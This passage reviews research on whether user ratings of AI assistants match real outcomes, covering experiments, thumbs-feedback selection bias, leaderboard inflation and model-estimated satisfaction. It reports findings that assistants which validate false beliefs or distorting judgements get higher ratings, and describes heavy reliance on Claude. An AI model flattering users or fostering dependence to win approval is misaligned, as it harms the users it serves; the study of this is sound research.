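Ratings and results agreed in an experiment on spoken alerts. Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, had 114 people watch a grid of 24 changing numbers from four drones and click on any that became critical. Before each scene, a briefing told them about some of the problems to come. For one group, the assistant announced problems in full, in order, until it ran out of time. For the other group, it shortened alerts about problems people already expected and used the time saved to warn them about other problems.

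| Measure | Full alerts | Shortened alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Critical problems caught | 78.5% | 85.8% |
| Scenes in which people rated the assistant helpful | 83.8% | 92.9% |

The group that caught more problems also rated its assistant helpful more often, even though nobody saw a score or got feedback. Participants may have noticed when the assistant failed to warn them. The full-alert version did not warn of any problems that arose late in a scene, and it often just beeped when it had no time left for a message.

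At the end of the session, participants answered ten questions about the assistant and the task. The groups differed on only one. People with the shortened alerts agreed more that the assistant had told them what they needed to know (p = 0.016), but this difference was not significant after a correction for testing several questions. The exit survey alone would have given a researcher little reason to prefer the assistant that helped people catch more problems.

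Timing is one likely reason, since questions asked at the end miss details. One participant found the task so demanding that they struggled to recall even a single scene. Each person also gave 20 scene ratings, and the average of those is more stable than a single answer. Several of the exit questions were about other things, such as mental demand and frustration. Those answers don't contradict the result, because people can catch more problems without finding the work easier.

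The experiment shows agreement between two groups. It doesn't show that the individuals who caught the most problems gave the highest ratings, or that people rated their own best scenes highest.

### More satisfied, less careful

An assistant can raise satisfaction for a good reason and still make users less likely to catch its mistakes. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people three everyday decisions each, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and then followed their answers. Everyone got one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. For example, a faulty recommendation might be a lock that users could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

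| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty recommendations where the person named the fault | 38% | 30% |

The differences in the first four rows are statistically significant, but the one in the last row isn't. People who had answered questions were more likely to accept both correct and faulty recommendations, but they were no better at telling them apart. The gap in acceptance between the two kinds was 24 percentage points for them and 22 for the others.

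The higher satisfaction was partly deserved. The recommendations fitted people's tastes better, and requests for changes because of a personal preference fell from 19% to 11% of cases. But that benefit also seems to have made people less watchful. People who answered questions accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere. In Nadia's case, the assistant might have asked whether she wanted to claim for the laptop all at once or over several years. She would have felt better understood, but the assistant could still have calculated the figure without allowing for her private use.

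Ratings of individual recommendations did reflect some of the errors. People rated faulty recommendations 0.35 points less useful than correct ones on a seven-point scale. The gap was small, probably because people missed many of the faults. They accepted 92% of the faulty paragraphs when they later said they hadn't noticed the fault, compared with 24% when they said they had.

### An exercise coach with and without empathy

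The alert and recommendation studies lasted under an hour for most people. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) followed users of an exercise-coaching chatbot on WhatsApp for six weeks. Participants switched each week between a version told not to show empathy, a standard version, and one that responded to users' feelings with techniques from clinical practice.

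Li and colleagues argue that empathy helped people even though they didn't notice or particularly want it. The version without empathy often had the highest ratings. Its average satisfaction was 3.93 out of 5, compared with 3.83 for the most empathetic version. Over a week, however, daily steps fell by an average of 96 with the version without empathy and rose by an average of 99 with the most empathetic one.

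None of these differences is statistically significant. The analysis covers only 13 of the 33 people who began the study, and the average weekly changes in steps have margins of roughly 800 to 1,350 steps either way. An earlier review put the typical benefit of exercise chatbots at 735 steps a day, so this study could have missed an effect of that size. Participants also reported their own step counts on the same form as their opinions of the chatbot, so the counts are not an independent outcome, although reading a number from a phone leaves less room for error than judging a conversation.

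There is better evidence that people's intention to follow the advice, and their confidence that they could, changed more favourably over time with the most empathetic version than with the unempathetic one. But both measures are self-reported, so the study doesn't show whether anyone exercised more, or whether ratings agreed with results.

People may be polite to chatbots when they rate them. One participant said in an interview that they had at first hesitated to criticise the stress-relief exercises, "afraid that the bot would be mad at me".

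### Why a weak correlation doesn't prove users wrong

Random error in either measure weakens the correlation between them. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this in 1904, and the formula is now known as the correction for attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between satisfaction and task success is 0.6, the rating has a reliability of 0.5 and the measure of success has a reliability of 0.8. Measurement error will reduce the observed correlation to about 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or 0.38. A researcher might then conclude that satisfaction accounts for 14% of the variation in success, when the true figure is 36%.

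Averaging several ratings makes the measure more reliable. If each rating has a reliability of 0.5, the average of four has a reliability of 0.8, by the same formula that makes Cronbach's alpha rise with the number of items. The observed correlation then rises to 0.48, even though people judge no better than before.

Noise can't fully explain these results, though. Hornbæk and Law found a correlation of only 0.164 between satisfaction and effectiveness. For the true correlation to be 0.6, both measures would need a reliability of about 0.27, which is very poor. Random error also doesn't push an average in one direction, so it is unlikely to explain the 39-percentage-point gap between what METR's developers believed and what the trial measured. The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If a good mood makes someone both praise a chatbot and round up their step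 count, the correlation will look stronger than it is.

A correlation can also be low because the two measures are about different things, such as effort and speed, or how well a recommendation suits someone's taste and whether it meets a deadline. The rating may then be an accurate measure of something else. A narrow range of scores can also lower the correlation, for example when nearly every answer is good or nearly everyone gives a rating of 4.

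### What a good comparison needs

Experiments should measure the outcome with something other than the user's impression, such as a click on the right number, an expert's answer or a database that shows whether the booking went through. The measure should also cover what the user wanted. Zheng and colleagues didn't count every request for a change as a sign that the person had spotted an error, because many people wanted changes for reasons of taste.

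Researchers should compare a rating of one answer with that answer's accuracy, and a rating of a whole session with the session's results. If each person rates several answers, some right and some wrong, researchers can check whether people rate the right ones higher. Differences in how harshly people rate then matter less. Planting known errors, as Zheng and colleagues did, ensures that there are enough wrong answers to compare.

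Researchers should also record what users knew when they gave a rating. Users who have seen the result are answering a different question from those who haven't, and may revise an earlier rating. Asking for ratings both before and after users see the result would show how much of the disagreement between ratings and results comes from missing information and how much from users caring about things besides the result.

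The right analysis depends on what the ratings are for. A developer choosing between two versions needs to know whether the version with better ratings also gets better results, which the alert study tested. A developer using ratings to find bad conversations needs to know whether low ratings identify failures, and a difference between two groups can't show that. Someone who wants to quote users' estimates as facts, such as "three times as fast", needs to know whether the estimates are right on average.

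These experiments need more participants than many studies have. A researcher needs about 50 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.38 at the usual significance threshold, and about 290 for a correlation as weak as Hornbæk and Law's 0.164.

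## Ratings collected inside deployed products

Most people who use a deployed product never give a rating, whereas nearly everyone in the experiments above did because the researchers asked them to. A company with a million conversations may have ratings for only ten thousand, and it has to judge whether those resemble the rest.

### What the buttons and pop-ups record

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons usually appear under each reply, so users decide whether and when to rate. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (Unell, Fuentes and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built into a hospital's patient records that shows both buttons after every reply, with a box for an optional comment. Meta's BlenderBot 3, a research chatbot that went online in 2022, showed users who gave a thumbs-down a list of reasons to choose from, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical".

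Some feedback buttons record only approval or only disapproval. OpenAI's Playground, a site where developers try out models, gives a thumbs-down button to organisations that agree to share feedback. Meta has collected hearts, which record only approval, from users of its assistant. Neither type of rating is enough on its own to calculate a positivity rate.

The company chooses when to show a pop-up survey. Claude Code's session survey appears at random, with a probability that users can set. Anthropic records when someone presses "Dismiss", so it can count at least some of the people who saw the question and declined to answer. A missing thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating is harder to interpret, because the user may have been content, indifferent or unaware of the buttons. Anthropic also lets employers survey their staff inside Claude. A small card appears once per person, at a natural break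 in their work. This avoids interrupting people, but those who give up halfway through a task may never reach such a break.

Rating a reply can give the company the whole conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user gives a Claude reply a thumbs up or down, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and may train models on it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that rating a ChatGPT reply this way may make the whole conversation available for training, even if the user has opted out. For the Claude Code survey, Anthropic stores only the rating, asks separately for permission to see the transcript, and doesn't use the responses for training.

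Storing the conversation with a rating lets developers see what went wrong, which a score alone doesn't show, but it also gives people a reason not to rate. Someone who has discussed a divorce has more to lose by sharing the conversation than someone who asked for a recipe, so conversations about private matters may be under-represented among the ratings. The effect will be small if few users know that rating a conversation shares it.

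### Response rates and their denominators

Published response rates vary enormously, partly because researchers divide by different things. This table shows the share of replies, conversations and users with at least one rating:

| Product | Replies | Conversations | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant used at Google | 0.6% | 2% | – |
| Hospital-records assistant | 1.6% | – | – |
| BlenderBot 3 | about 4% | 19% | 31% |
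| Genomics agent in a small study | – | about 86.5% | 100% |

The first row comes from *Reading Between the Lines*. The BlenderBot figures come from *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023). Meta could truthfully have reported a response rate of 4%, 19% or 31% for the same set of clicks, depending on the denominator.

The share of interactions that receive a rating is easy to confuse with the share of users who leave one. Unell and colleagues counted 1,196 thumbs ratings on 74,729 interactions between September 2025 and April 2026, or 1.6%, but their discussion gives 1.6% as the share of users who left feedback. The share of users could be much higher, since a doctor may ask dozens of questions and rate only one answer.

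The genomics agent's 11 users, all enrolled in a study, submitted feedback 96 times over 111 conversations, a rate of 86.5%. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) treats this rate as a cautious estimate because one submission could cover several conversations. People who have agreed to give feedback will evidently do so for most of their conversations, but a consumer product can't enrol all its users in a study.

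People also report rating more often than these logs show. *Constraining Participation* (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users. Of the roughly 400 who had used the thumbs buttons, 53% said they used them at least about half the times they used ChatGPT. Someone could truthfully say this while rating only one reply in each long session. But people who fill in surveys are probably also unusually willing to click thumbs, so the survey has its own selection bias.

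### How the worse assistant can get the better score

A low response rate does harm mainly when the users who click are not typical. Suppose 1,000 people use assistant A and 700 of them are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users and 3% of the dissatisfied ones click, A gets 7 thumbs up and 9 down, a positivity rate of 44%. Assistant B satisfies only 600 of its 1,000 users, but 2% of the satisfied users click, along with 3% of the dissatisfied ones. B gets 12 thumbs up and 12 down, a rate of 50%, so it scores higher than A even though it satisfies fewer users.

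The general relation is:

thumbs up ÷ thumbs down = (satisfied ÷ dissatisfied) × (u ÷ d)

Here u is the share of satisfied users who click, and d is the share of dissatisfied users who click. The formula gives 7/3 × 1/3 = 7/9 for A and 3/2 × 2/3 = 1 for B.

Only the ratio of u to d matters, so a higher response rate doesn't by itself correct the score. If 30% of A's satisfied users and 90% of its dissatisfied users clicked, nearly half of all users would rate the assistant, but its positivity rate would still be 44%. Having a million users instead of a thousand would make that figure more precise without correcting the bias.

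An assistant B that is worse than assistant A may still have satisfied users who click more often, perhaps because B is friendlier or because its button is easier to see. Random assignment in an A/B test makes the two groups of users alike, but people decide whether to click after they have used the assistant, so the raters in one group can still differ from those in the other. Counting thumbs per 1,000 users instead of calculating the share that are up doesn't reliably help. In this example, B has more thumbs down than A (12 against 9), which correctly suggests that it is worse, but it also has more thumbs up (12 against 7), which suggests that it is better.

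### Data that would correct the score

A company can't work out u and d from the thumbs alone. A's 7 up and 9 down could come from 70% of users being satisfied, as in the example. The counts would be the same if 90% were satisfied and the dissatisfied were nearly twelve times as likely to click, or if 44% were satisfied and everyone was equally likely to click. To tell these cases apart, the company needs information from people who didn't click.

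The most direct way to measure users' satisfaction is to survey a random sample of them and try hard to get answers. About 350 answers for each assistant would give an 80% chance of detecting the ten-point difference between A and B. However, a pop-up that only 5% of people answer has the same weakness as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company could offer a small payment for answering to a random group of those who ignored the pop-up, and check whether their opinions differ from those of the people who answered it.

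A developer could also have other people judge a random sample of unrated replies, as Xu and colleagues did for BlenderBot. Users had liked about 51,000 replies and disliked about 56,000, so 48% of the ratings were positive. Crowdworkers judged 82.5% of the unrated sample to be good.

Selection explains only part of this gap. The crowdworkers also judged samples of the replies that users had rated. Weighted by how often users gave each kind of rating, about 68% of these replies were good in the crowdworkers' view. Users had therefore tended to rate worse replies than usual, which accounts for about 14 points. The other 20 points come from disagreement about the same replies, since crowdworkers approved of about half the replies that users had disliked. The crowdworkers may have been too lenient because they had no stake in the conversation, or some users may have disliked good replies, as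 some people were deliberately trying to provoke the chatbot.

The thumbs ratings were still informative, because crowdworkers approved of 90% of the liked replies. A thumbs-down was a reasonable way to find replies worth checking, but the share of ratings that were positive was a poor estimate of how many replies were good.

If a company knows who its users are, it can weight the ratings so that each group counts in proportion to its use of the product. Unell and colleagues report that in the hospital's cardiology department, physicians rejected 9 of the 10 replies they rated and nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Together, 80% of these ratings were positive, but if the two groups used the assistant equally often, weighting would reduce the figure to 54%. Ten ratings from physicians are far too few to make that figure reliable, but the example shows how much the result can depend on who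 submits ratings. Across the hospital, residents (doctors in training) used the assistant often and rarely rated it, while registered nurses rated more than most. The researchers' model for predicting rejections relied on the user's job and department and on which language model had answered, and it did almost as well without the user's question as with it.

Weighting corrects for differences between groups but not within them. If dissatisfied physicians are three times as likely to click as satisfied physicians, the weighted figure for physicians will still be too low.

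*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) tests a statistical correction for selection bias in user ratings. The study took a public collection of answers that GPT-4 had already scored, treated those scores as the truth, and simulated users who rated answers more often on some topics and when dissatisfied. The raw average of the simulated ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A model that grouped conversations by topic and started from rough assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users give ratings was wrong by 4 to 13 points. Without those assumptions, every version of the model tested was wrong by 22 to 33 points.

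Morandi and Viswanathan think operators can infer the necessary assumptions from their own feedback, using how often a thumbs-up arrives and how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. This seems too optimistic. Assistant A has 9 thumbs-down for every 7 thumbs-up, but its dissatisfied users were three times as likely to click as its satisfied ones, and operators couldn't work out that ratio from the counts. The paper also mentions a real product whose raw score of 34% became 83% after correction. That example comes from an earlier publication about the same method, and the 83% is an estimate, so it can't confirm that the correction works.

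Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may be good enough for some comparisons within a product, even without correction for selection bias. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100,000 random US conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and another 100,000 that had at least one thumbs rating. Because of concerns about selection bias, it used the second sample only for its ratings. Across types of work, the share of ratings that were positive correlated above 0.75 with the share of tasks that a language model judged complete. Both measures were low for making images and analysing data. The ratings therefore seem to show what Copilot was relatively bad at, though the language model may have missed the same errors as the users.

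### What people approve of on Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study done mostly at Anthropic, is the largest published analysis of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on an AI assistant. It sampled 563,612 rated Claude interactions, about 43,000 for each month from October 2024 to October 2025 and fewer from November. It used rated conversations because Anthropic keeps them longer than others. The paper doesn't give a response rate.

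The share of Claude's ratings that were positive was between 72.8% and 75.7% in the last three months of 2024 and had reached 83.7% by October 2025. BlenderBot's share was 48%. Most of Claude's ratings were positive, so the common assumption that people mostly give ratings to complain doesn't hold for every product. The rise in Claude's rate may mean that Claude got better, or that different people were rating it or rating different things. Software development made up a shrinking share of the rated conversations, while the share about personal topics grew.

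The main question was whether people approve of conversations that could leave them worse off. Language models labelled each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, an assistant might agree that a user's neighbours are spying on them, call their partner "toxic", or write every message they send to someone they are dating. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than usual.

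Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. The positivity rate was again above the baseline when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. It was well below the baseline when they appeared to have acted against their own values or taken on a judgement that wasn't theirs. Those users often expressed regret, for example by writing that a message they had sent "wasn't me".

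This fits what happened to Nadia, who had no reason to withdraw her thumbs-up until she read the official guidance. But some of the contrast comes from how the models assigned the labels. They identified regretted actions by the user's expressions of regret, and a person who has just expressed regret is unlikely to click thumbs-up. They identified false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from pleased users. So the result shows that ratings follow what users have realised by the time they click. It doesn't show that distorted beliefs are less harmful than distorted actions, or that users will eventually notice the harm and rate accordingly.

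The paper lists several limits. The labels and ratings apply to whole conversations, so a user may have liked a part that had nothing to do with the distortion. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who confide in an assistant may also give higher ratings in general. The pattern held across all subject areas, so topic alone is less likely to explain it, but differences between users still could.

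The classifiers were imperfect too. More than 95% of their labels were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but an error of one level can turn a "mild" case into a "moderate" one, and the cutoff used in the analysis fell between those two levels.

In randomised experiments by Cheng and colleagues, approving replies got higher ratings than disapproving ones, which provides the missing comparison for one kind of conversation. The two studies make a fairly strong case that ratings can rise for reasons that are bad for the user. The Claude data show this pattern in real use, and the experiments show that the reply itself can cause it.

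The share of rated conversations with these labels also grew during the year, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%. Sharma and colleagues can't say why it grew. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started rating. Complaints about simple failures may also have become rarer as the models improved, so that personal conversations made up a larger share of those rated. Thumbs data can't separate these explanations, because the same click adds a conversation to the sample and sets its score.

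### Public side-by-side voting

Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), the leaderboard where people vote between two unnamed models, also depends on volunteers. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes the voters as a large community of model enthusiasts. The site turns their votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them.

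Voting on pairs avoids the problem with assistants A and B. Each voter judges both models at once, so one model can't gain simply because its satisfied users click more often. But visitors still decide whether to take part and what to ask, so a model can rank first among people who enjoy testing models and do worse for people like Nadia. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) adds that developers may tune their models to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

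Developers can also choose which scores the public sees. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few companies, mainly Meta, Google and Amazon, could privately test several versions of a model on the site and publish only their preferred version's score. One company tested 27 versions before a release.

This inflates scores even when every voter is honest. If a company enters ten copies of the same model, some will win more votes than others by chance, so publishing only the best result gives a score that is too high. In the paper's simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several versions on the real site and found that this could raise the best score even when the models were identical.

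Part of the gain can be legitimate. If the ten versions really differ, the best-scoring one is probably better than average, and choosing it is ordinary product development. But readers can't tell how much of a score is improvement and how much is luck unless they know how many versions the company tried. Cohere, whose research lab contributed to the paper, sells models that compete on the leaderboard. That is a reason to check the claims carefully, but it doesn't change the statistical effect of picking the best of ten.

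LMArena, now called Arena, said it planned improvements in response to *The Leaderboard Illusion* but disputed several of its facts. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* cites official statistics from April 2025 that put open models, which anyone can download, at 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. If so, *The Leaderboard Illusion* exaggerated how far the leaderboard favours companies that keep their models closed. This doesn't answer the objection to selective publication, since a company can still gain by hiding its worse results however many open models there are.

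The leaderboard still uses public votes on answers from unnamed models. It remains useful for learning which answers its visitors prefer, and large gaps between models with many votes are unlikely to be due to chance. A small lead means little without knowing how many private versions the developer tested.

### Do people come back?

Retention is the share of users who return within some period, such as a week or a month. Its clear advantage over thumbs ratings is that it includes users who never rate anything. Returning also takes more effort than clicking, so it is harder to dismiss as politeness. If people in an A/B test return more often to one version over several weeks, that version must have given them more reason to return or made it harder to stop.

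People return to an assistant for many reasons besides good help. Their employer may pay for it, their old conversations may be stored there, or they may open it out of habit. Some people stay away because the assistant solved their problem. Someone who got the right answer about a tax form may not need to come back until next year.

People can also return to an assistant because they depend on it, and measuring retention alone would count them among the product's most successful users. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025, Sharma and colleagues examined about 3,850 that showed moderate or severe reliance on the assistant. In the most severe group, conversations ran from 40 to more than 300 exchanges. Users asked what to do before almost every action, including whether to shower or eat first. They worried about reaching their message limit, and some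 kept returning after saying they meant to act on their own.

Intensive use isn't always harmful. Most of the people in these conversations had some human support, and the assistant may have given them help they otherwise lacked. The study examined each conversation separately, so it can't show whether reliance made people return more often over the following months. The researchers compare the risk to that of social media, where people can get used to a product gradually and notice the downsides only once they depend on it.

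They did look for a link between popularity and potential harm. In months when mental health made up more of the rated conversations, a larger share of those conversations had the potential to distort beliefs, values or actions (a correlation of 0.92). For software development, the correlation was −0.92. These figures are weak evidence that people come back for the harmful conversations, because they rest on about 14 months of data, and any two things that rise steadily over a year will correlate strongly. They also measured popularity by a topic's share of the rated conversations, not by how many people returned to it.

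Retention and ratings can also distort each other. Suppose 700 of an assistant's 1,000 users are satisfied, and 90% of the satisfied users and half of the dissatisfied ones return the next month. The assistant now has 780 users, of whom 630 are satisfied, so satisfaction has risen from 70% to 81% even though neither the assistant nor anyone's opinion of it has changed. This could explain some of the rise in Claude's positivity rate. To find out, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first week and ask those who left why they stopped.

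## Satisfaction estimated by a model instead of reported by the user

Users rate so few of their conversations with a deployed product that many developers have a model estimate satisfaction for the rest. A model can score every conversation without interrupting the user. But it is hard to check whether its scores match the ratings users would have given, because most conversations have no rating to compare against.

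### Predicting ratings from behaviour

*Automatic Online Evaluation of Intelligent Assistants* (Jiang, Awadallah and colleagues, 2015) estimated user satisfaction with Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant for phones. Sixty interns at an IT company each did ten tasks, such as texting a contact or checking an exchange rate, and rated their satisfaction after each one. The researchers then trained classifiers to predict whether the user was satisfied, using only what had happened during the task.

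Some of the best predictors of satisfaction were sequences of actions. Cortana was 3.84 times as likely to carry out the first command immediately in a satisfied session as in a dissatisfied one. Users who ignored a list of options from Cortana and gave a new command were almost always dissatisfied. Dissatisfied users of phone functions also made more requests than satisfied ones (4.12 on average, compared with 1.68) and repeated themselves more. People who were unhappy with the speech recognition tended to speak more slowly.

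With all these signals combined, the classifier correctly predicted satisfaction in 88.6% of sessions involving phone functions, such as calls and alarms, and 82.2% of web searches. It was less accurate on open-ended chat. *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues, 2016) raised accuracy from 71% to 81% by adding touch and voice signals to clicks and queries. Signals of how people read the results helped a lot.

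The classifiers predicted users' own ratings well, but on tasks such as phone calls, where users could usually see whether the assistant had succeeded and their behaviour showed it. A companion paper, *Understanding User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants* (2016), found that satisfaction depended mostly on completing the task when people made a phone call, and on how much effort they spent when they planned a night out. A classifier trained on phone calls may therefore misjudge whether someone choosing a restaurant is satisfied.

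### Scoring transcripts with a rubric

People who type to a chat assistant leave fewer clues of this kind, but they write more, and a language model can read what they write. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, introduced a method called SPUR (Supervised Prompting for User satisfaction Rubrics). It has three steps:

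1. Researchers take conversations already labelled as satisfied or dissatisfied and ask a language model what in the user's messages points to that label.
2. The model condenses these reasons into two short lists, or rubrics, one of signs of satisfaction and one of signs of dissatisfaction.
3. The model checks each new conversation against both lists and produces a score.

*Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) prints a prompt for the last step. The model must return the numbers of the matching rubric items, a verdict of satisfied or dissatisfied, a confidence from 0 to 1 and a one-sentence reason. A developer can then see, for example, that a conversation scored badly because the user had to repeat a request. Lin and colleagues found SPUR more accurate and easier to interpret than methods that turn the text into numerical vectors and classify those.

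SPUR has done worse when tested by other researchers. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) compared its own method with SPUR on three public sets of dialogues, and SPUR labelled only about half of the examples correctly. The comparison is a little unfair to SPUR, because these datasets have a third label, neutral, which SPUR doesn't predict, so the researchers had to count scores near zero as neutral.

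Rubrics also make assumptions about what users' behaviour means. *BoRP* gives a conversation 5 out of 5 for strong praise or warm thanks, 4 if the user asks a related follow-up question or moves on to similar tasks, 3 for a neutral reaction and 1 for insults or total rejection. Nadia's "great, thanks" would probably get a 4 or a 5, close to the 4 she gave in the survey.

### Sentiment in the next message

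The Google study *Reading Between the Lines* used a simpler method, based on the assumption that a user's next message often contains a reaction to the previous answer. It covered 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside the company over nine weeks in 2025. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, labelled each message after the first on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. Pasted error messages tended to look negative, so the researchers used a second prompt to separate them from the developer's own words, which the model then scored again. The researchers converted the labels to numbers from −1 to 1 and averaged them over each conversation.

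| | Thumbs | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the method could cover | all | 83% |
| Turns with a positive or negative signal | 0.6% | about 8% |
| Conversations the method could cover | all | 67% |

The missing third of conversations had only one user message, so they contained no reaction to score. Some of those developers presumably got what they needed and left, and others gave up.

Only 32 turns had both a thumb and a non-neutral sentiment label. The two agreed more often than chance, with a correlation of about 0.5, but 32 turns are too few to say much more. Two of the paper's authors therefore also read a sample of about 50 messages per category in context. The model's label matched theirs 75% of the time overall and 85% for negative messages.

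Human readers agreed with 75% of the model's neutral labels, and the model called about three-quarters of all turns neutral. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, the model missed a reaction in about 19% of turns, more than twice as many as it caught. This is a rough figure from a small sample, and the human readers could count a smooth move to the next step as satisfaction even if the message contained no emotion. Still, the average sentiment of a conversation is a doubtful measure of how satisfied people were. The paper recommends the method mainly for finding conversations worth reading, and the method seems well suited to that.

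The paper's labels are also guesses about what the developers felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) had better evidence, because it used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages, 17.8% came straight after such a reply. The study tested whether models could pick out these messages, scoring them by roughly the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random guessing scores 17.8%.

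When estimating users' satisfaction, GPT-5.1 scored about 26% from the user's message alone. Its score fell to about 20% when it also saw the reply the user was reacting to, apparently because it mistook ordinary changes of subject for dissatisfaction. Small models trained on the users' labels reached 33%. One dissatisfied user had asked for an Instagram profile text and replied to the assistant's attempt with just "SHORTER". Many people who ask for a shorter version are happy with the first one, so the word alone doesn't show that the user was dissatisfied.

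### Combining a few ratings with many predictions

A developer can use both ratings and predictions. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* combined them in a study of OpenHands, an open-source programming agent, with 15,000 users and more than 36,000 sessions. Whenever the agent stopped working, the chat window invited the user to rate it from one to five stars. Users rated 1,747 sessions, about 5% of the total, and gave an average of 4.07 stars.

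The researchers described each session with 15 features, including the tone of the user's messages, apparent mistakes by the agent and whether it had pushed code to the project's repository. They trained a model to predict the stars from these features and applied it to the unrated sessions as well. The estimate of average satisfaction is then:

estimate = R + λ(U − P)

The estimate is R + λ(U − P), where R is the average rating, P is the average prediction for the rated sessions, U is the average prediction for the unrated ones, and λ is a weight that shrinks when the predictions follow the ratings poorly. Suppose users gave 4.1 stars on average, and the model predicts an average of 3.9 for those sessions and 3.7 for the unrated ones. With λ at 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.7 − 3.9) = 4.0. If the model always predicts half a star too low, U and P are both too low by the same amount,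 so the error cancels out when P is subtracted from U.

The formula assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. The researchers checked this and found that users had sent more messages in the rated sessions, while the other features differed little. This gives the assumption some support, but satisfied and dissatisfied users may still have clicked at different rates.

In A/B tests, users rated the agent 5.86% higher with Claude Sonnet 4 than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 7.83% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4. Showing users a plan of the work raised ratings by 3.1%.

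Adding the predictions narrowed the confidence intervals by 39.5% on average. For the two Claude models, the interval went from [−3.95%, 11.78%] to [1.99%, 8.06%], which excludes zero. This improvement is hard to explain, because the best model's predictions correlated with users' ratings at only 0.29, and with a correlation that low, the formula can narrow an interval by about 4% at most. Narrowing it by 39.5% takes a correlation of about 0.8. The researchers may have trained the model on some of the rated sessions they then used in the formula, which would make its predictions look better than they are. The differences for the two Claude models and for planning became significant only with the predictions added, so they are less certain than the paper suggests.

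The study also compared ratings with seven programming benchmarks, each matched to a similar type of task. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of the benchmarks, but users preferred Claude on four of the task types. The widest gap was in writing programs from scratch, where GPT-5 scored 19% higher on the benchmark and 17.9% lower in the ratings. That kind of benchmark gives the agent a complete specification and no user to talk to, so it leaves out much of what users were rating.

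The paper also reports a negative correlation between the two sets of results across the seven types of task, giving −0.18 in one place and −0.11 in another, but the differences it lists give a correlation of about +0.3. With seven data points, some based on as few as 35 ratings, none of these figures is distinguishable from zero. The benchmark and user results clearly disagreed for some types of task, but there is no good evidence that they were negatively correlated overall.

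GPT-5's users sent 32% fewer messages, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people gave up early. On Cortana, fewer requests were a sign of satisfaction. Both may be right, since placing a phone call should take one request and writing a program takes many. But a model trained on one product would confuse satisfied and dissatisfied users of the other.

### Whose satisfaction did the model predict?

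The software-agent study also tested model judges, which are language models prompted to score a transcript directly. Their scores correlated with users' ratings at 0.14 to 0.23 and were off by 1.7 to 2 stars on average, compared with about one star for the trained predictors. The judges also generally gave lower scores than the users did.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding*, seem to have had much more success. They had a DeepSeek model score the replies in 378 coding conversations from 1 to 5 and reported the results as "human satisfaction". Questions about databases scored highest, at 3.99, and fixing configuration problems scored lowest, at 2.69. Experts and graduate students reviewed a sample of the scores and agreed with more than 87% of them.

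Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*. They interviewed 21 computer scientists who used a research tool that reads a person's chosen papers, infers a profile of their interests and writes reports to suit them. The participants were satisfied with 73% of its outputs. The researchers then had four model judges predict which outputs each person had liked, giving them the same papers and context the person had seen, along with six examples. There were two liked outputs for every disliked one, so always answering "liked" would be right two-thirds of the time. None of the judges did significantly better than that.

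| Study | Who supplied the correct answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Experts and students | Over 87% agreement |
| *Reading Between the Lines* | Two of the paper's authors | 75% agreement |
| Saito and colleagues | Users | 26% for GPT-5.1, against 18% for guessing |
| *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* | Users | Correlations of 0.14–0.23 for model judges |
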